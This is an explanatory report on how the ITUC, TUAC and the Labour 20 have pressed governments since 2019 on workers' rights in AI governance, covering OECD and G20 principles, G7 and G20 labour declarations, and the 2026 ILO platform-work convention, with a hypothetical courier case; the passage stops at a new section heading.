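# Global trade unions on AI governance: the ITUC and the Labour 20 since 2019

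## Who speaks for workers, and what they first asked for, 2019 to 2022

Since the late 2010s the international trade union movement has asked governments to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of workers' rights. Unions want workers to know when an employer uses software to rate them, to be able to contest the result, and to have a say in the technology before employers introduce it. They have taken these demands to the forums where governments draw up common positions: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich democracies; the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies; the United Nations (UN); and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. Most of what governments have agreed there is voluntary. The main exception is a treaty the ILO adopted in June 2026 on platform work, which is work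 organised through a digital platform such as a delivery or ride-hailing app.

### The organisations and their standing

The largest union body is the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), whose members are national union organisations. Its 340 affiliates represent 191 million workers in 169 countries and territories, according to ITUC's *Decent Work Drives Change* (2025). The global union federations group unions by sector. Of these, UNI Global Union, which covers services such as finance, commerce, post and telecommunications, matters most in the early history of AI policy. It serves over 20 million workers in more than 150 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Digital trust*.

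Unions speak through the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) at the OECD, the Labour 20 (L20) at the G20, and the Labour 7 (L7) at the G7. The L20 is made up of unions from the G20 countries and is an official G20 "engagement group". The ITUC and TUAC coordinate the L20 and L7, and employers have counterparts in each forum. The G20 Information Centre's *Labour 20* lists the L20's texts back to the Cannes summit of 2011.

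| Forum | Who speaks for labour | What labour can do | What governments usually produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | TUAC | Advise and nominate experts | Recommendations without legal force |
| G7 and G20 | L7 and L20 | Advise | Declarations without legal force |
| UN | Workers and Trade Unions Major Group, among other channels | Answer consultations | Mostly non-binding resolutions and declarations |
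| ILO | Workers' delegates from each country | Vote | Conventions, binding on countries that ratify them, and non-binding recommendations |

The ILO is the exception because workers' delegates vote on its conventions. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes. Workers cast about a quarter of the votes, so they need allies to pass a convention or block one.

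Elsewhere, unions exert influence by getting their wording into texts that others sign. After the G20 labour ministers met in September 2020, the L20 (2020) compared their declaration with an earlier draft and listed the changes it thought its advocacy might explain. These changes, none of which concerned AI, included six references to working with finance ministers and other colleagues, a mention of migrant workers among vulnerable groups, and paid sick leave. The L20 also complained that governments report on their own progress without peer pressure or independent review.

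### What the unions were worried about

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Suppose a warehouse gives its packers gloves with sensors, and a program times how long they take to pack each item, ranks them and offers next week's best shifts to the fastest. A packer who drops down the ranking may not know what the gloves recorded or whom to ask about it.

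The unions' usual remedy is social dialogue, which covers any negotiation, consultation or exchange of information among governments, employers and unions. In the warehouse, management might only tell the union what the gloves record, or it might ask for the union's opinion before buying them. The two sides might also bargain collectively and sign an agreement, for instance that nobody loses a shift because of the program's score alone. A government that promises social dialogue could mean any of these.

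UNI Global Union wrote its *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* as demands for unions and shop stewards to take to management. Roger Clarke, who scored 22 sets of AI principles against a common list, dates the document to December 2017, half a year before Google published its own principles. Its main demand was transparency, according to the summary in Altiorem's *Top 10 principles for ethical artificial intelligence*. UNI wanted workers to learn of the decisions that AI systems produce, and outsiders to be able to scrutinise how the systems work. It wanted its affiliates to write the principles into collective agreements and into global framework agreements, which are deals between a multinational company and a union federation. It also wanted a worldwide convention on ethical AI. The entry for OECD's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI* in a catalogue of AI tools quotes UNI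 calling this convention "the most viable guarantee for human survival", a larger claim than most later union texts make.

### Inside the OECD's expert group

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to outline principles for AI. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the members, so TUAC could name its own people. According to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC's secretariat and Christina Colclough of UNI represented labour at the first meeting, in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. The group had more than 50 members from governments, industry, universities, civil society and unions. It had met four times by February 2019. It then sent its paper to the digital policy committee, which approved a draft recommendation in March.

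TUAC had already complained that many policy proposals on the social effects of AI "start and end with education and training", while collective bargaining and funds for workers in transition were still missing from some of the debates. It wanted a rule that humans stay in command, with a right to an explanation; money to help workers keep or change jobs when AI alters their tasks; a place for unions in industrial planning; audits of machine learning for bias and security risks; and compulsory validation when developers test a system.

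OECD ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and one of the few things ministers agreed on at the meeting. TUAC (2019) noted that they failed to agree on a comprehensive joint statement for the third year in a row.

Clause 2.4 contains the main promises to workers. Governments agreed that they should "take steps, including through social dialogue, to ensure a fair transition for workers", such as training throughout working life, support for people displaced by AI, and access to new job opportunities. They should also promote responsible use of AI at work to make jobs safer and better, and aim to share the benefits fairly. Under other clauses, the people and firms that develop or run AI should respect internationally recognised labour rights, make people aware that they are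 interacting with an AI system, "including in the workplace", and give anyone adversely affected enough information to challenge the outcome.

The principles gave TUAC part of what it had asked for. They included social dialogue and a transition for workers, though governments wrote "fair transition" instead of "just transition", the unions' established term from climate policy. The principles do not contain the words "collective bargaining". No government promised a fund, and testing stayed voluntary. Training, which TUAC thought overused as a remedy, came first among the examples. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that countries are expected to do their best to meet, but it has no legal force. When ministers revised the text in 2024, they added social protection to the support for displaced workers in clause 2.4, which otherwise changed little. They also added labour rights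 to the risks that AI developers and users should manage.

### What TUAC welcomed and what it still wanted

TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*, published on the day the recommendation was adopted, praised the recognition of unions as stakeholders, the link between AI and human rights, and above all the clause on transition. UNI Global Union published a near-identical statement with sharper quotations. Christy Hoffman, its general secretary, said the use of AI should not be "self-regulated and left to the big tech companies". Colclough, who had sat in the expert group, said unions must now use the text to hold governments accountable. Both saw the principles as a foundation for national law.

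TUAC then named the areas that it thought needed more attention:

- Algorithmic transparency, for example about how online platforms set the prices that determine workers' earnings.
- Liability when a machine harms a worker's physical or mental health, along with protection of the worker's autonomy.
- Protection of workers' data, and standards for monitoring performance through AI, including through smart gloves and sensors.
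- Bias in AI systems that personnel departments use.

The OECD text covers each of these in general terms, with clauses on transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. These clauses give a packer in the warehouse no particular right against an employer, and they give the union no right to see the program. TUAC responded that workers and their representatives should negotiate the goals of a technology "from the very beginning", and that governments should strengthen bargaining and co-determination rights. Co-determination, best known from Germany, gives elected employee representatives a share in certain company decisions. TUAC also asked for union seats on the observatory the OECD was setting up to track AI policy.

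### The G20 version

The G20 took up the principles within weeks. Its trade and digital economy ministers attached them to their statement of 8 and 9 June 2019, and the leaders welcomed them at their Osaka summit later that month. This brought the text to countries outside the OECD, including China and India. The G20 principles are not binding either, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) noted.

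The wording is almost the same as the OECD's, but the G20 gives the two sections different status. In its opening sentence, the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles in the first section, which include labour rights and disclosure in the workplace, but only "takes note of" the recommendations in the second, which include the fair transition and social dialogue. In diplomatic usage, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it, so the clause that TUAC valued most has weaker standing in the G20 text than in the OECD's.

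### Matsuyama: a wider demand

The G20's labour ministers met in Matsuyama, Japan, on 1 and 2 September 2019. The L20 (2019) prepared a statement for them with about twenty demands, on subjects from pensions to modern slavery. One paragraph covered technology. It referred to "algorithmically generated decisions" rather than AI, but its demands went well beyond the OECD text.

The L20 wanted a "global normative framework" on data, privacy, monopoly and labour rights, with worker representation whenever employers introduce new technology. It also asked the G20 to launch negotiations, outside the World Trade Organization (WTO), on a standard for the protection and use of personal data, including workers' data. The same effort would protect workers against surveillance and against automated decisions, which the L20 described as often discriminating. The OECD had supplied principles for the people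 who build and run AI, but the unions wanted negotiated rules.

The statement drew on the ILO's Centenary Declaration for the Future of Work, adopted that same summer. In the declaration, the ILO's 2019 conference, held in its hundredth year, called for all workers to have adequate protection: their fundamental rights, an adequate minimum wage, limits on working time, and safety and health at work. Unions call this the labour protection floor. It appealed to them because it applied to all workers, at a time when many platform companies classed their drivers and couriers as self-employed. Delegates also agreed that data protection and platform work needed a policy response. Courts cannot enforce a declaration, but workers had voted on the wording of this one, and the L20 cited it in nearly every statement over the next three years.

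At Matsuyama, the L20 also asked for labour representation in the meetings of other ministers and of leaders. Digital ministers had handled the AI principles, and trade ministers were handling data. In September 2025, T20/L20's *Outcomes Statement* (2025), from a joint meeting of the L20 and the G20's think-tank group, still described labour perspectives as "largely unrepresented" in the G20 process.

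### Why not the WTO?

The insistence on a forum outside the WTO was a response to an announcement at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, when a group of governments said they would negotiate trade rules for electronic commerce. More than 80 countries eventually joined the talks, according to the digital-rights network APC, with the declared aim of making online trade easier for consumers and companies.

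ITUC's *“E-commerce” push at WTO threatens to undermine labour standards* sets out the union objection to trade rules that companies wanted. The rules would guarantee that data could flow freely across borders and ban laws that make a firm open a local office or keep its servers in the country. A worker whom an app had underpaid or dismissed would then struggle to sue a company with no presence in the country, because a domestic court would have little to act on. Sharan Burrow, then the ITUC's general secretary, named algorithmic bias, workplace surveillance and electronic blacklists of union members as existing abuses that governments must stay free to regulate. Trade rules are binding, unlike the AI principles, so a government might have promised transparency under the principles and given up the means to enforce it in a trade agreement.

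In March 2020, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned that the WTO talks risked deregulating access to source code and algorithms, which would make digital multinationals harder to regulate. ETUC (2020) linked this risk to the growing monitoring of workers. It also held that the WTO lacked the expertise and mandate for data governance and did not involve unions adequately.

The WTO e-commerce rules that worried the unions were still unsettled in 2019. Hufbauer and Lu (2019), in *Global E-Commerce Talks Stumble on Data Issues, Privacy, and More*, found China, the European Union and the United States far apart on data flows, server location and source code, the issues that troubled the unions. Yet the political push for the talks was strong. At the same Osaka summit that welcomed the AI principles, 24 delegations launched an "Osaka Track" to speed them up, as Project DISCO's *Japan,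 G20 Shine Spotlight on Digital Trade* reported.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, contains such rules. *Gottwald Testimony* (2024), given to a committee of the US Congress, criticised the agreement's broad prohibition on government access to companies' source code and algorithms. It also criticised the ban on requirements to store data locally, which has no public-policy exception. The agreement does let regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation. This weakens the union case somewhat, but it is less help to a regulator who wants to inspect hiring software before anyone has complained. ETUC's *Position on EU Digital Trade Agreements with 3rd countries* (2024) shows that European unions were still asking for safeguards on data flows and source code.

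### What the pandemic displaced

In early 2020 the L20 seemed ready to build on the G20 AI Principles. Its priorities for the Saudi presidency of the G20, dated 3 February, had 17 points, the last five on technology. The L20 (2020) proposed a "comprehensive international framework" that would start from the AI Principles and add new principles for data, regulation of workplace surveillance, and social dialogue over new technology in public services.

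Covid-19 then dominated the agenda. In its statement to the labour ministers' meeting of September 2020, the L20 (2020) wrote about lost working hours, sick pay, stranded seafarers and a global fund for social protection. AI appears only once, in a quotation from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and "Fairness in digitalisation" is the last item. The L20 (2020) did not mention AI by name in its statement to the leaders' summit in November.

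But the pandemic changed what unions asked for on technology. Millions of people were working from home, where employers could watch them only through software. In the November text the L20 called for regulation of telework, a union role in regulating workplace surveillance, and union access to workplace data with "a say in data usage". It also wanted large technology companies to abandon what it called the surveillance business model. The following year the L20 (2021) asked labour ministers for employee ownership of data, rules on monitoring, and a voice for workers in strategic decisions. It mentioned algorithmic discrimination once, in a point about women's access to education and training.

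The G20 labour ministers were more explicit than the unions. Their declaration, *Fostering an Inclusive, Sustainable, and Resilient Recovery of Labour Markets and Societies* (2021), agreed at Catania in June, mentions AI twice and describes "the transparency, privacy, fairness and accountability of algorithmic management and monitoring" as a particular challenge. That wording is close to TUAC's 2019 list. The ministers attached policy options on remote and platform work, to be developed with unions and employers, but no binding duty. The L20 was pleased with the declaration, which closely matched its priorities except on investment in jobs, according to TUAC's *G20 labour and employment ministers declaration welcomed*.

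AI was still not a leading union cause at the summits. For the Rome summit of October 2021, TUAC's *G20 Rome summit* listed vaccines, climate-friendly jobs, a floor of rights and social protection among labour's demands. It mentioned data governance only in a supporting quotation about market concentration. The L20 gave digitalisation as a whole more prominence in 2022, when ITUC's *L20 Policy Recommendations to the G20 Labour and Employment Ministers, Bali, 2022* (2022) named it one of "three major challenges", alongside climate change and global health. But L20's *Labour 20 Statement to the G20 Leaders' Summit 2022* (2022) gave the regulation of AI at work only a few words in the seventh of its fourteen demands, between platform workers' rights and data rights. When the L20 assessed that year's labour ministers' meeting, it found the big gaps in jobs, wages and social protection.

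## What unions won in G7, G20 and UN declarations, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year government leaders were discussing AI at summits, focusing first on the companies that build it. The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and in October its leaders backed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. In their statement of 30 October, they stressed the potential of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and the need to manage risks (G7, 2023). A code for developers does little for a warehouse packer whose employer ranks her with software, so unions also wanted commitments about employers.

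### The G7 action plan on AI at work

At their June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan with "concrete actions" on decent work and workers' rights, according to TUAC's *G7 focuses on threats to peace and security*. TUAC wanted unions to help draw up the plan. The L7 opened its demands to the ministers with the principle of "human in control", which to unions means that a person with real authority must be able to overrule a system's decision about a worker.

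The ministers adopted the plan in Cagliari on 13 September 2024, as an annex to the G7 Labour and Employment Ministers' *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). Many of the risks they described are ones a union might have named, including "the misuse of digital surveillance of workers" and weaker collective bargaining power. They also warned that AI monitoring can add to time pressure and stress, and that employers might use the data to limit workers' right to organise.

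The ministers proposed milder remedies. For surveillance, they suggested better enforcement of existing privacy law, new rules if gaps appear, and limits on what employers can use workers' data for. They would encourage employers to tell workers and job applicants about the use of AI, and to explain it to them or their representatives on request. The packer's union could then ask what her sensor gloves record, but would have no right to refuse them.

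The ministers wanted unions involved in deploying AI, to "safeguard balanced power relations in the workplace". They also favoured collective bargaining "at all levels", including on the development, deployment and monitoring of AI. This was a clear gain in wording, because the OECD principles of 2019 had not mentioned collective bargaining. The ministers cited OECD surveys in which AI had better results for workers in firms that consulted them. This is a correlation, and firms that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

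The ministers also wrote that employers should stay responsible for employment decisions that an AI system makes. They said companies have a responsibility to give workers in the AI supply chain, such as people in poorer countries who label and review training data, "meaningful, well compensated jobs" and a way to report abuses.

The plan's actions are all "policy options for G7 members to consider". Most begin with words such as "encouraging" or "promoting", and none has a deadline. The ministers asked the ILO and the OECD to support them and to report back to the G7 on progress, which partly addresses the L20's 2020 complaint that governments assess themselves. But the plan has no targets, so the two organisations have little to measure progress against.

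The Canadian G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gave the members 94% for keeping their leaders' promise at Apulia to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". Seven of the eight members, counting the European Union, received full marks, and France received a partial mark. The score is generous, because a government could probably keep so broad a promise with a training scheme. It does not cover the labour ministers' plan.

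After the Cagliari meeting, TUAC's *Labour ministers agree G7 AI plan* criticised the ministers for barely mentioning a just transition and repeated that workers should take part in negotiations over introducing AI. Employers supported part of the union case, joining the L7 in a call for policies that keep humans in control of AI, according to TUAC's *Unions meet G7 ministers in Cagliari on wage growth*, which describes their joint statement. In March 2025, the L7 (2025) asked the next host, Canada, for social dialogue to share the costs and benefits of AI fairly.

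### Fortaleza: guidelines instead of regulation

The G20 labour ministers had met in Fortaleza, Brazil, two months before the Cagliari meeting. In L20's *Fighting Poverty and Inequalities in the World of Work* (2024), the unions asked them for "rights-based regulation" of AI and algorithmic management that would go "beyond ethical guidelines or codes of conduct". The unions also wanted a right to negotiate over the introduction of AI, automation and robotics, and over their effects on job security, health and safety, and pay.

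In their declaration of 26 July, the G20 Labour and Employment Ministers (2024) accepted much of the analysis. They recognised that employers can use new technology for surveillance, and that algorithms can reinforce discrimination in hiring, work allocation, earnings and promotion. They called the lack of transparency, privacy, fairness and human oversight in algorithmic management a growing challenge to decent work, and wanted social dialogue to deal with it. They also agreed to work towards a joint international response for platform workers and people in AI supply chains, "particularly those who curate data inputs".

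The unions did not win their main demand. They had asked for more than guidelines, but the ministers promised guidelines on safe AI and automation in the workplace, with a focus on discrimination and bias. The ministers also encouraged companies to use social dialogue "and other forms of consultation" when introducing digital technology, which an employer could satisfy with a staff survey. They endorsed collective bargaining in general terms but did not establish a right to bargain over AI.

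The unions still welcomed the declaration from the G20 labour and employment ministers' meeting (LEMM). TUAC's *G20 LEMM declaration aligns with trade union demands* listed the passages on algorithmic management and AI supply chains among the gains.

### The demands of 2025, clause by clause

The L20 (2025) was much more specific than before in its statement to the labour ministers who met in George, South Africa, in July 2025. It set out what workers and unions should be able to do when software runs part of a workplace.

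The L20 wrote that governments should provide for "the discontinuation of algorithms, and high-risk AI systems" that violate fundamental rights at work. The ILO counts among these rights the freedom to organise and bargain, freedom from discrimination, and a safe and healthy workplace. If a warehouse program marked down packers who went to union meetings, the employer would have to stop using it, and an explanation or compensation would not be enough. The L20 did not say whether a court, a regulator or a labour inspector would give the order, though it asked for stronger labour inspection.

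Human intervention had to be meaningful, with "authority to override automated decisions". A rule that only required a human somewhere in the process would allow a supervisor to approve every ranking because he had no time to check it or no power to change it, which would not protect workers.

Monitoring would need clear rules and workers' "prior informed and uncoerced consent". A packer who expects to lose her job if she refuses to wear monitoring gloves has not consented freely. This clause is the hardest to apply, because most employees depend on their employer for a living and the L20 did not say what should happen to someone who refuses. Collective bargaining partly solves this, because a union can refuse on behalf of the whole warehouse without any one packer risking her job.

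The L20 wanted employers to inform and consult unions regularly and in terms they can understand. It also wanted collective bargaining to be "part of the introduction and use of algorithms", which ruled out looser interpretations of social dialogue that don't require bargaining.

The last of these clauses covered the AI supply chain, including designers and engineers, data labellers and content moderators "in all countries". Moderators, who review violent and abusive material for online platforms, were a new group, because the Fortaleza and Cagliari texts mention workers who prepare training data but not moderators.

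The ministers in South Africa adopted none of the five, although G7 and G20 ministers had come closer a year before.

| L20 demand, 2025 | G7 ministers, 2024 | G20 ministers, 2024 | G20 ministers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using systems that violate workers' rights | Consider penalties for breaches of health and safety rules on AI | Guidelines to prevent discrimination and bias | Nothing specific |
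| Human power to override decisions | Human oversight according to risk; employer stays responsible | Lack of human oversight named as a problem | Nothing specific |
| Informed, uncoerced consent to monitoring | Encourage disclosure; poor consent named as a concern | Surveillance named as a risk | Nothing specific |
| Bargaining over introduction and use | Promote bargaining on development, deployment and monitoring | Encourage social dialogue or other consultation | Bargaining endorsed in general, not for AI |
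| Protection along the AI supply chain | Promote decent work for data workers | Work towards an international response | Nothing specific |

### What South Africa's G20 adopted

The *G20 2025 Labour and Employment Ministerial Declaration*, known as the Fancourt Declaration, mentions neither algorithmic management nor the monitoring of workers. On AI, it refers back to the G20 principles of 2019. It reaffirms earlier commitments in general but does not mention the guidelines that the ministers had promised at Fortaleza.

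Most of its digital section concerns social protection, the subject on which the two sides came closest. The L20 had asked for human oversight and quick appeals wherever governments use algorithms to allocate benefits. The ministers acknowledged that digital technology might exclude vulnerable groups from social protection, but did not promise appeals. The L20 had also asked them to work for an ILO convention on platform work, and its statement to the G20 as a whole, *Fostering Solidarity, Equality and Sustainability through a New Social Contract* (2025), called for that convention to protect workers from algorithmic management. The ministers only took note of the ILO negotiations.

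The text may be thinner partly because South Africa had built its presidency around inequality. The ministers' firmest promises were numerical targets on young people out of work and on women's employment and pay. *Labour in the G20* (2025), published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, described the United States, the next host, as unwilling to endorse even a joint declaration by labour ministries. That would make any ambitious text harder to agree on, but it does not prove that anyone removed stronger wording on AI.

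The unions, too, had other priorities. According to TUAC's *L20 Summit calls for a New Social Contract* (2025), union leaders used their session with the heads of government delegations to discuss inequality, real wages and labour's share of national income. Veronica Nilsson, TUAC's general secretary, regretted afterwards that the declaration lacked a strong reference to living wages, but TUAC did not complain about the missing language on AI.

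G20 leaders met in Johannesburg in November 2025 without the United States, as IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* noted. The AI section of their declaration (G20, 2025) lists human rights, transparency, regulation and "appropriate human oversight" among the matters governments must address. It does not mention workers, and decent work and labour rights appear under industrial policy. TUAC's *G20 Leaders’ Summit* (2025) welcomed the reference to oversight, although "appropriate" leaves each government to decide how much power the human overseer should have.

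### The UN and the Paris summit

At the UN, governments adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024 and attached to it the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. Neither is a treaty. In the Compact, governments undertook to develop training for workers in occupations affected by digitalisation and automation, and linked this to decent work. TUAC already thought training was overused as a remedy, and the commitment falls well short of the right to negotiate over AI that the L20 was demanding from the G20 that year. But the Compact also opened a new channel, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which unions made a submission in 2026.

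France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories wanted AI to shape the future of work for the better, and they supported a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs, training and working conditions. They also mentioned that AI might help foster social dialogue. Observatories can give unions evidence for bargaining, but they do not oblige employers to bargain.

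### Who may speak as the L20

The L20 has no vote, so it depends on the host government's willingness to listen. In 2023 India hosted the G20, and the Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh (BMS), a Hindu nationalist union confederation close to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, chaired the L20. The ITUC, which had founded and convened the L20 with TUAC, said the government had insisted on this choice after months of negotiation. It condemned the decision as interference in union affairs and a breach of freedom of association. It added that China and Saudi Arabia had respected its role when they hosted the G20, though neither has independent unions.

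A platform of ten Indian union centres proposed the Indian National Trade Union Congress, an ITUC affiliate, as L20 chair. Most of the other nine did not belong to the ITUC, so the objection had support outside the organisation. About ten centres stayed away from the L20 meeting in Patna in June, according to Madhyamam's *10 trade unions boycott G-20 labour meet*.

The Indian government presented the matter as routine. Its press office, the PIB (2023), described the BMS as India's largest union and the L20's "appointed chair", without saying who had appointed it. In a written answer to parliament, *Participation of Trade Unions in L20 Meetings* (2023), the Ministry of Labour & Employment acknowledged that some unions had "expressed their concern" and said that many delegates from India and abroad had attended.

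Two groups therefore met as the L20 that year. IndustriALL, the global union federation for industry, reported that the ITUC held its own summit online on 4 and 5 September. The labour ministers of Argentina and Brazil, a senior US labour official and the head of the ILO spoke at it, according to TUAC's *G20 India* (2023). But India had kept the ITUC and TUAC out of the labour ministers' meeting in July. TUAC found some positive references to platform workers' conditions in the leaders' declaration, but nothing of substance on workers' rights.

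When Brazil hosted the G20 in 2024, the L20 again met just before the ministers, who then adopted the Fortaleza wording on algorithmic management. Access probably helped, but Brazil's government was also friendlier to unions, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025. According to TUAC's *G20* (2026), the L20 was warning by March 2026 that the US had sidelined the engagement groups, including unions, and was ignoring employment, development, health and education. Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, said the host had taken "almost all labor and employment issues off the agenda". These accounts come from the unions themselves and do not describe any formal decision to abolish the L20. Unlike the earlier dispute in India over which unions would represent labour, the complaint in 2026 was that the host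 was not interested in hearing from unions at all.

The L20 carried on without the host, and union leaders met online in February. South Africa's chief G20 negotiator and the labour ministers of Brazil and Spain joined a later event. In its statement to G20 governments, the L20 asked for "strong rules on artificial intelligence and technology" to protect jobs, rights, privacy and democracy. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. If employment stays off the agenda, there will be no labour ministers' declaration in which unions can seek better wording on AI.

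## The ILO convention and the OECD company guidance, 2025 to 2026

At the ILO, unions could seek a binding text on which workers' delegates would vote, which the G7 and G20 had never offered them. They began with platform work, where software already does much of the managing. An app may set a courier's pay, assign her deliveries, rate her and lock her out. The company often treats her as self-employed, so much of labour law does not apply to her. The World Bank's estimates of how many people work through apps range from 154 million to 435 million, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters.

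The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) says in *Historic victory for platform workers* that it campaigned for a convention for more than eight years. The formal process took about three years. In March 2023 the ILO's Governing Body, its executive council, put platform work on the agenda of the June 2025 conference and chose a procedure with two rounds of negotiation, according to an ILO training presentation.

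### The first round and the employers' case

In June 2025 delegates first decided, by 1,480 votes to 1,064, that the text should be a binding convention, with a recommendation to add detail, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*. The totals are high because ILO committees weight votes to give governments, employers and workers equal strength. Employers' delegates and some governments, including Switzerland, India and the United States, opposed the decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025).

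The harder dispute was over algorithmic management. *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights* (Silliman Bhattacharjee and Shivakumar, 2025) recounts that the employers, the United States and China called rules on it "mission creep". The employers argued that a delivery app's software decides which courier gets an order, but also which restaurant reaches customers and at what price. They said the second function belongs to commercial and competition law, in which the ILO has no role, so a labour convention might clash with national commercial codes. They added that it could burden small and medium-sized firms.

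Employers also objected that the rules could slow innovation and expose information that intellectual property law protects, according to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026). The World Employment Confederation, which represents private employment agencies, argued in *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) that many countries already had rules on platform work and courts kept setting new precedents, so a detailed global standard might soon contradict them or become redundant.

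The workers' side replied that the convention would not affect genuine commercial dealings. They said that labour law ordinarily covers pay, working time and discipline, whether a supervisor or a program decides them. The European Union and Chile agreed.

The same software can manage workers and run a market, as the employers said, but a duty to tell a courier why she lost her account does not set meal prices. Their objection to detailed rules was stronger, because a rule that suits a large ride-hailing company may not suit a small cleaning agency.

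According to the World Employment Confederation, delegates covered only about 15% of the proposed text in the first round. Employers were pleased that the text was moving towards general principles. Between the rounds, ITUC (2025) urged the ILO's staff to base the next year's talks on the existing draft, including its passages in square brackets, and not to reopen fundamental debates. It said most governments had wanted to move forward on automated systems and data protection.

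### A deal behind closed doors

In June 2026, the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled the most contentious articles in private talks with the committee's chair present, including those on responsible use of automated systems, on explanation and review, and on suspension. This account comes from *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026), by Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto who assisted the workers' group during the negotiations and had drafted a model convention at the ITUC's request.

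The deal annoyed some of the workers' allies. In its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union welcomed the rules on algorithms but said governments should not receive an agreement between employers and unions "as a fait accompli". Governments would have to ratify and implement the convention, but they had little chance to shape these articles. The private talks also left little record of what the negotiators meant, which matters because much of the wording is vague.

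The vagueness helped employers accept the convention. Nation Thailand reported that Roberto Suarez Santos, head of the International Organisation of Employers, said the text respected national legal systems and let each country determine employment status by its own criteria. The United States Council for International Business, an employers' group, praised the same feature, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and other parts of the "solidarity economy".

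The conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it. Lorenzo Riboni, the US representative, said that in such a varied sector "overly rigid rules hinder innovation and harm workers that they intend to help". RIPESS reported that no other government voted against the convention. Each government has two votes, so if that report is correct, at least four of the eight votes against came from employers' or workers' delegates.

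The United Kingdom, India, Argentina and Chile abstained. Accounts of some other votes differ. RIPESS lists Germany among the abstainers, while Le Poidevin reports that it voted in favour. A year earlier, China had complained that rules on algorithms were mission creep and Chile had defended them, but China voted for the convention and Chile abstained.

### A courier loses her account

The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention covers automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, whether or not they use AI. The convention does not mention AI by name. All its duties fall on governments, which must then impose them on platforms.

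Suppose a courier lives in a country that has ratified the convention and written it into law. She opens her app and finds that software has suspended her account for suspected fraud, because her phone's location did not match several customers' addresses. The locations didn't match because she was delivering to tower blocks with poor reception.

Under Article 13, the platform should have told the courier before she started that it used automated systems, and how far they affected her working conditions or access to work. It should also have told her union, if she had one. This duty applies to both employees and self-employed workers. But Bot Populi, an online publication on technology and society, notes that the article does not specify what platforms must disclose about the data they use or the goals they build into a system. The courier might have learned that software checks for fraud,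 but not that it relies on her phone's location.

Article 15 lets a platform worker ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements and access to work. The platform must answer "without unreasonable delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days. De Stefano thinks a proper answer would name the main factors behind the decision, such as ratings, customer complaints or signs of fraud. If the platform tells her only that she broke its terms of service, she has little to contest.

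The courier can also ask for a review because her account is suspended. Platforms must offer one "as appropriate" when an automated decision withholds money owed to a worker, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the working relationship. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in platforms' explanations and reviews. De Stefano argues that this must mean a person who can look at the facts, hear the courier's side and reverse the decision. His reading is sensible, since running the same data through the same program again would hardly be a review. But this requirement is not explicit in the text, and Bot Populi warns that a narrow interpretation could let an employee simply approve the software's decision.

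Her own data may be her best evidence, and Article 16 gives her the right to request access to it and to have errors corrected. She could ask for the location records and show the errors in them. She can also request erasure, subject to record-keeping laws. The platform must not reuse her data in ways that conflict with the convention's other rights. In De Stefano's view, this bars the platform from searching her data for signs of union activity.

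Article 17 requires governments to prohibit suspensions on discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds. An honest mistake about her location is not discrimination, so she would have to show that the suspension was otherwise unlawful. De Stefano argues that arbitrary or groundless suspensions can qualify because they may breach the legal duty of good faith. The outcome would then depend largely on her country's courts. If she had lost her account after joining a strike, she could rely on the convention's guarantee of freedom of association, but Article 17 does not mention retaliation against strikers.

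Another article gives her access to a fair and effective way to settle the dispute. But Article 15 does not require that her account stay open or that she be paid while she waits for the review, so if she lives on each week's deliveries, a long wait could harm her as much as a hostile reviewer.

Small changes to the story would weaken her position. Article 15 applies when an automated system generates the decision, so the platform might argue that it did not apply if the software had only recommended a suspension and a manager had clicked "confirm". If the software had left her account open but sent her fewer orders, she could ask for an explanation but might have no right to a review. De Stefano would treat some hidden demotions as a form of suspension under Article 17.

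Her employment status could matter too, since Article 15 requires governments to take it into account. De Stefano thinks self-employed workers are still covered, but according to Bot Populi, the wording leaves this in doubt.

### A warehouse employee faces similar software

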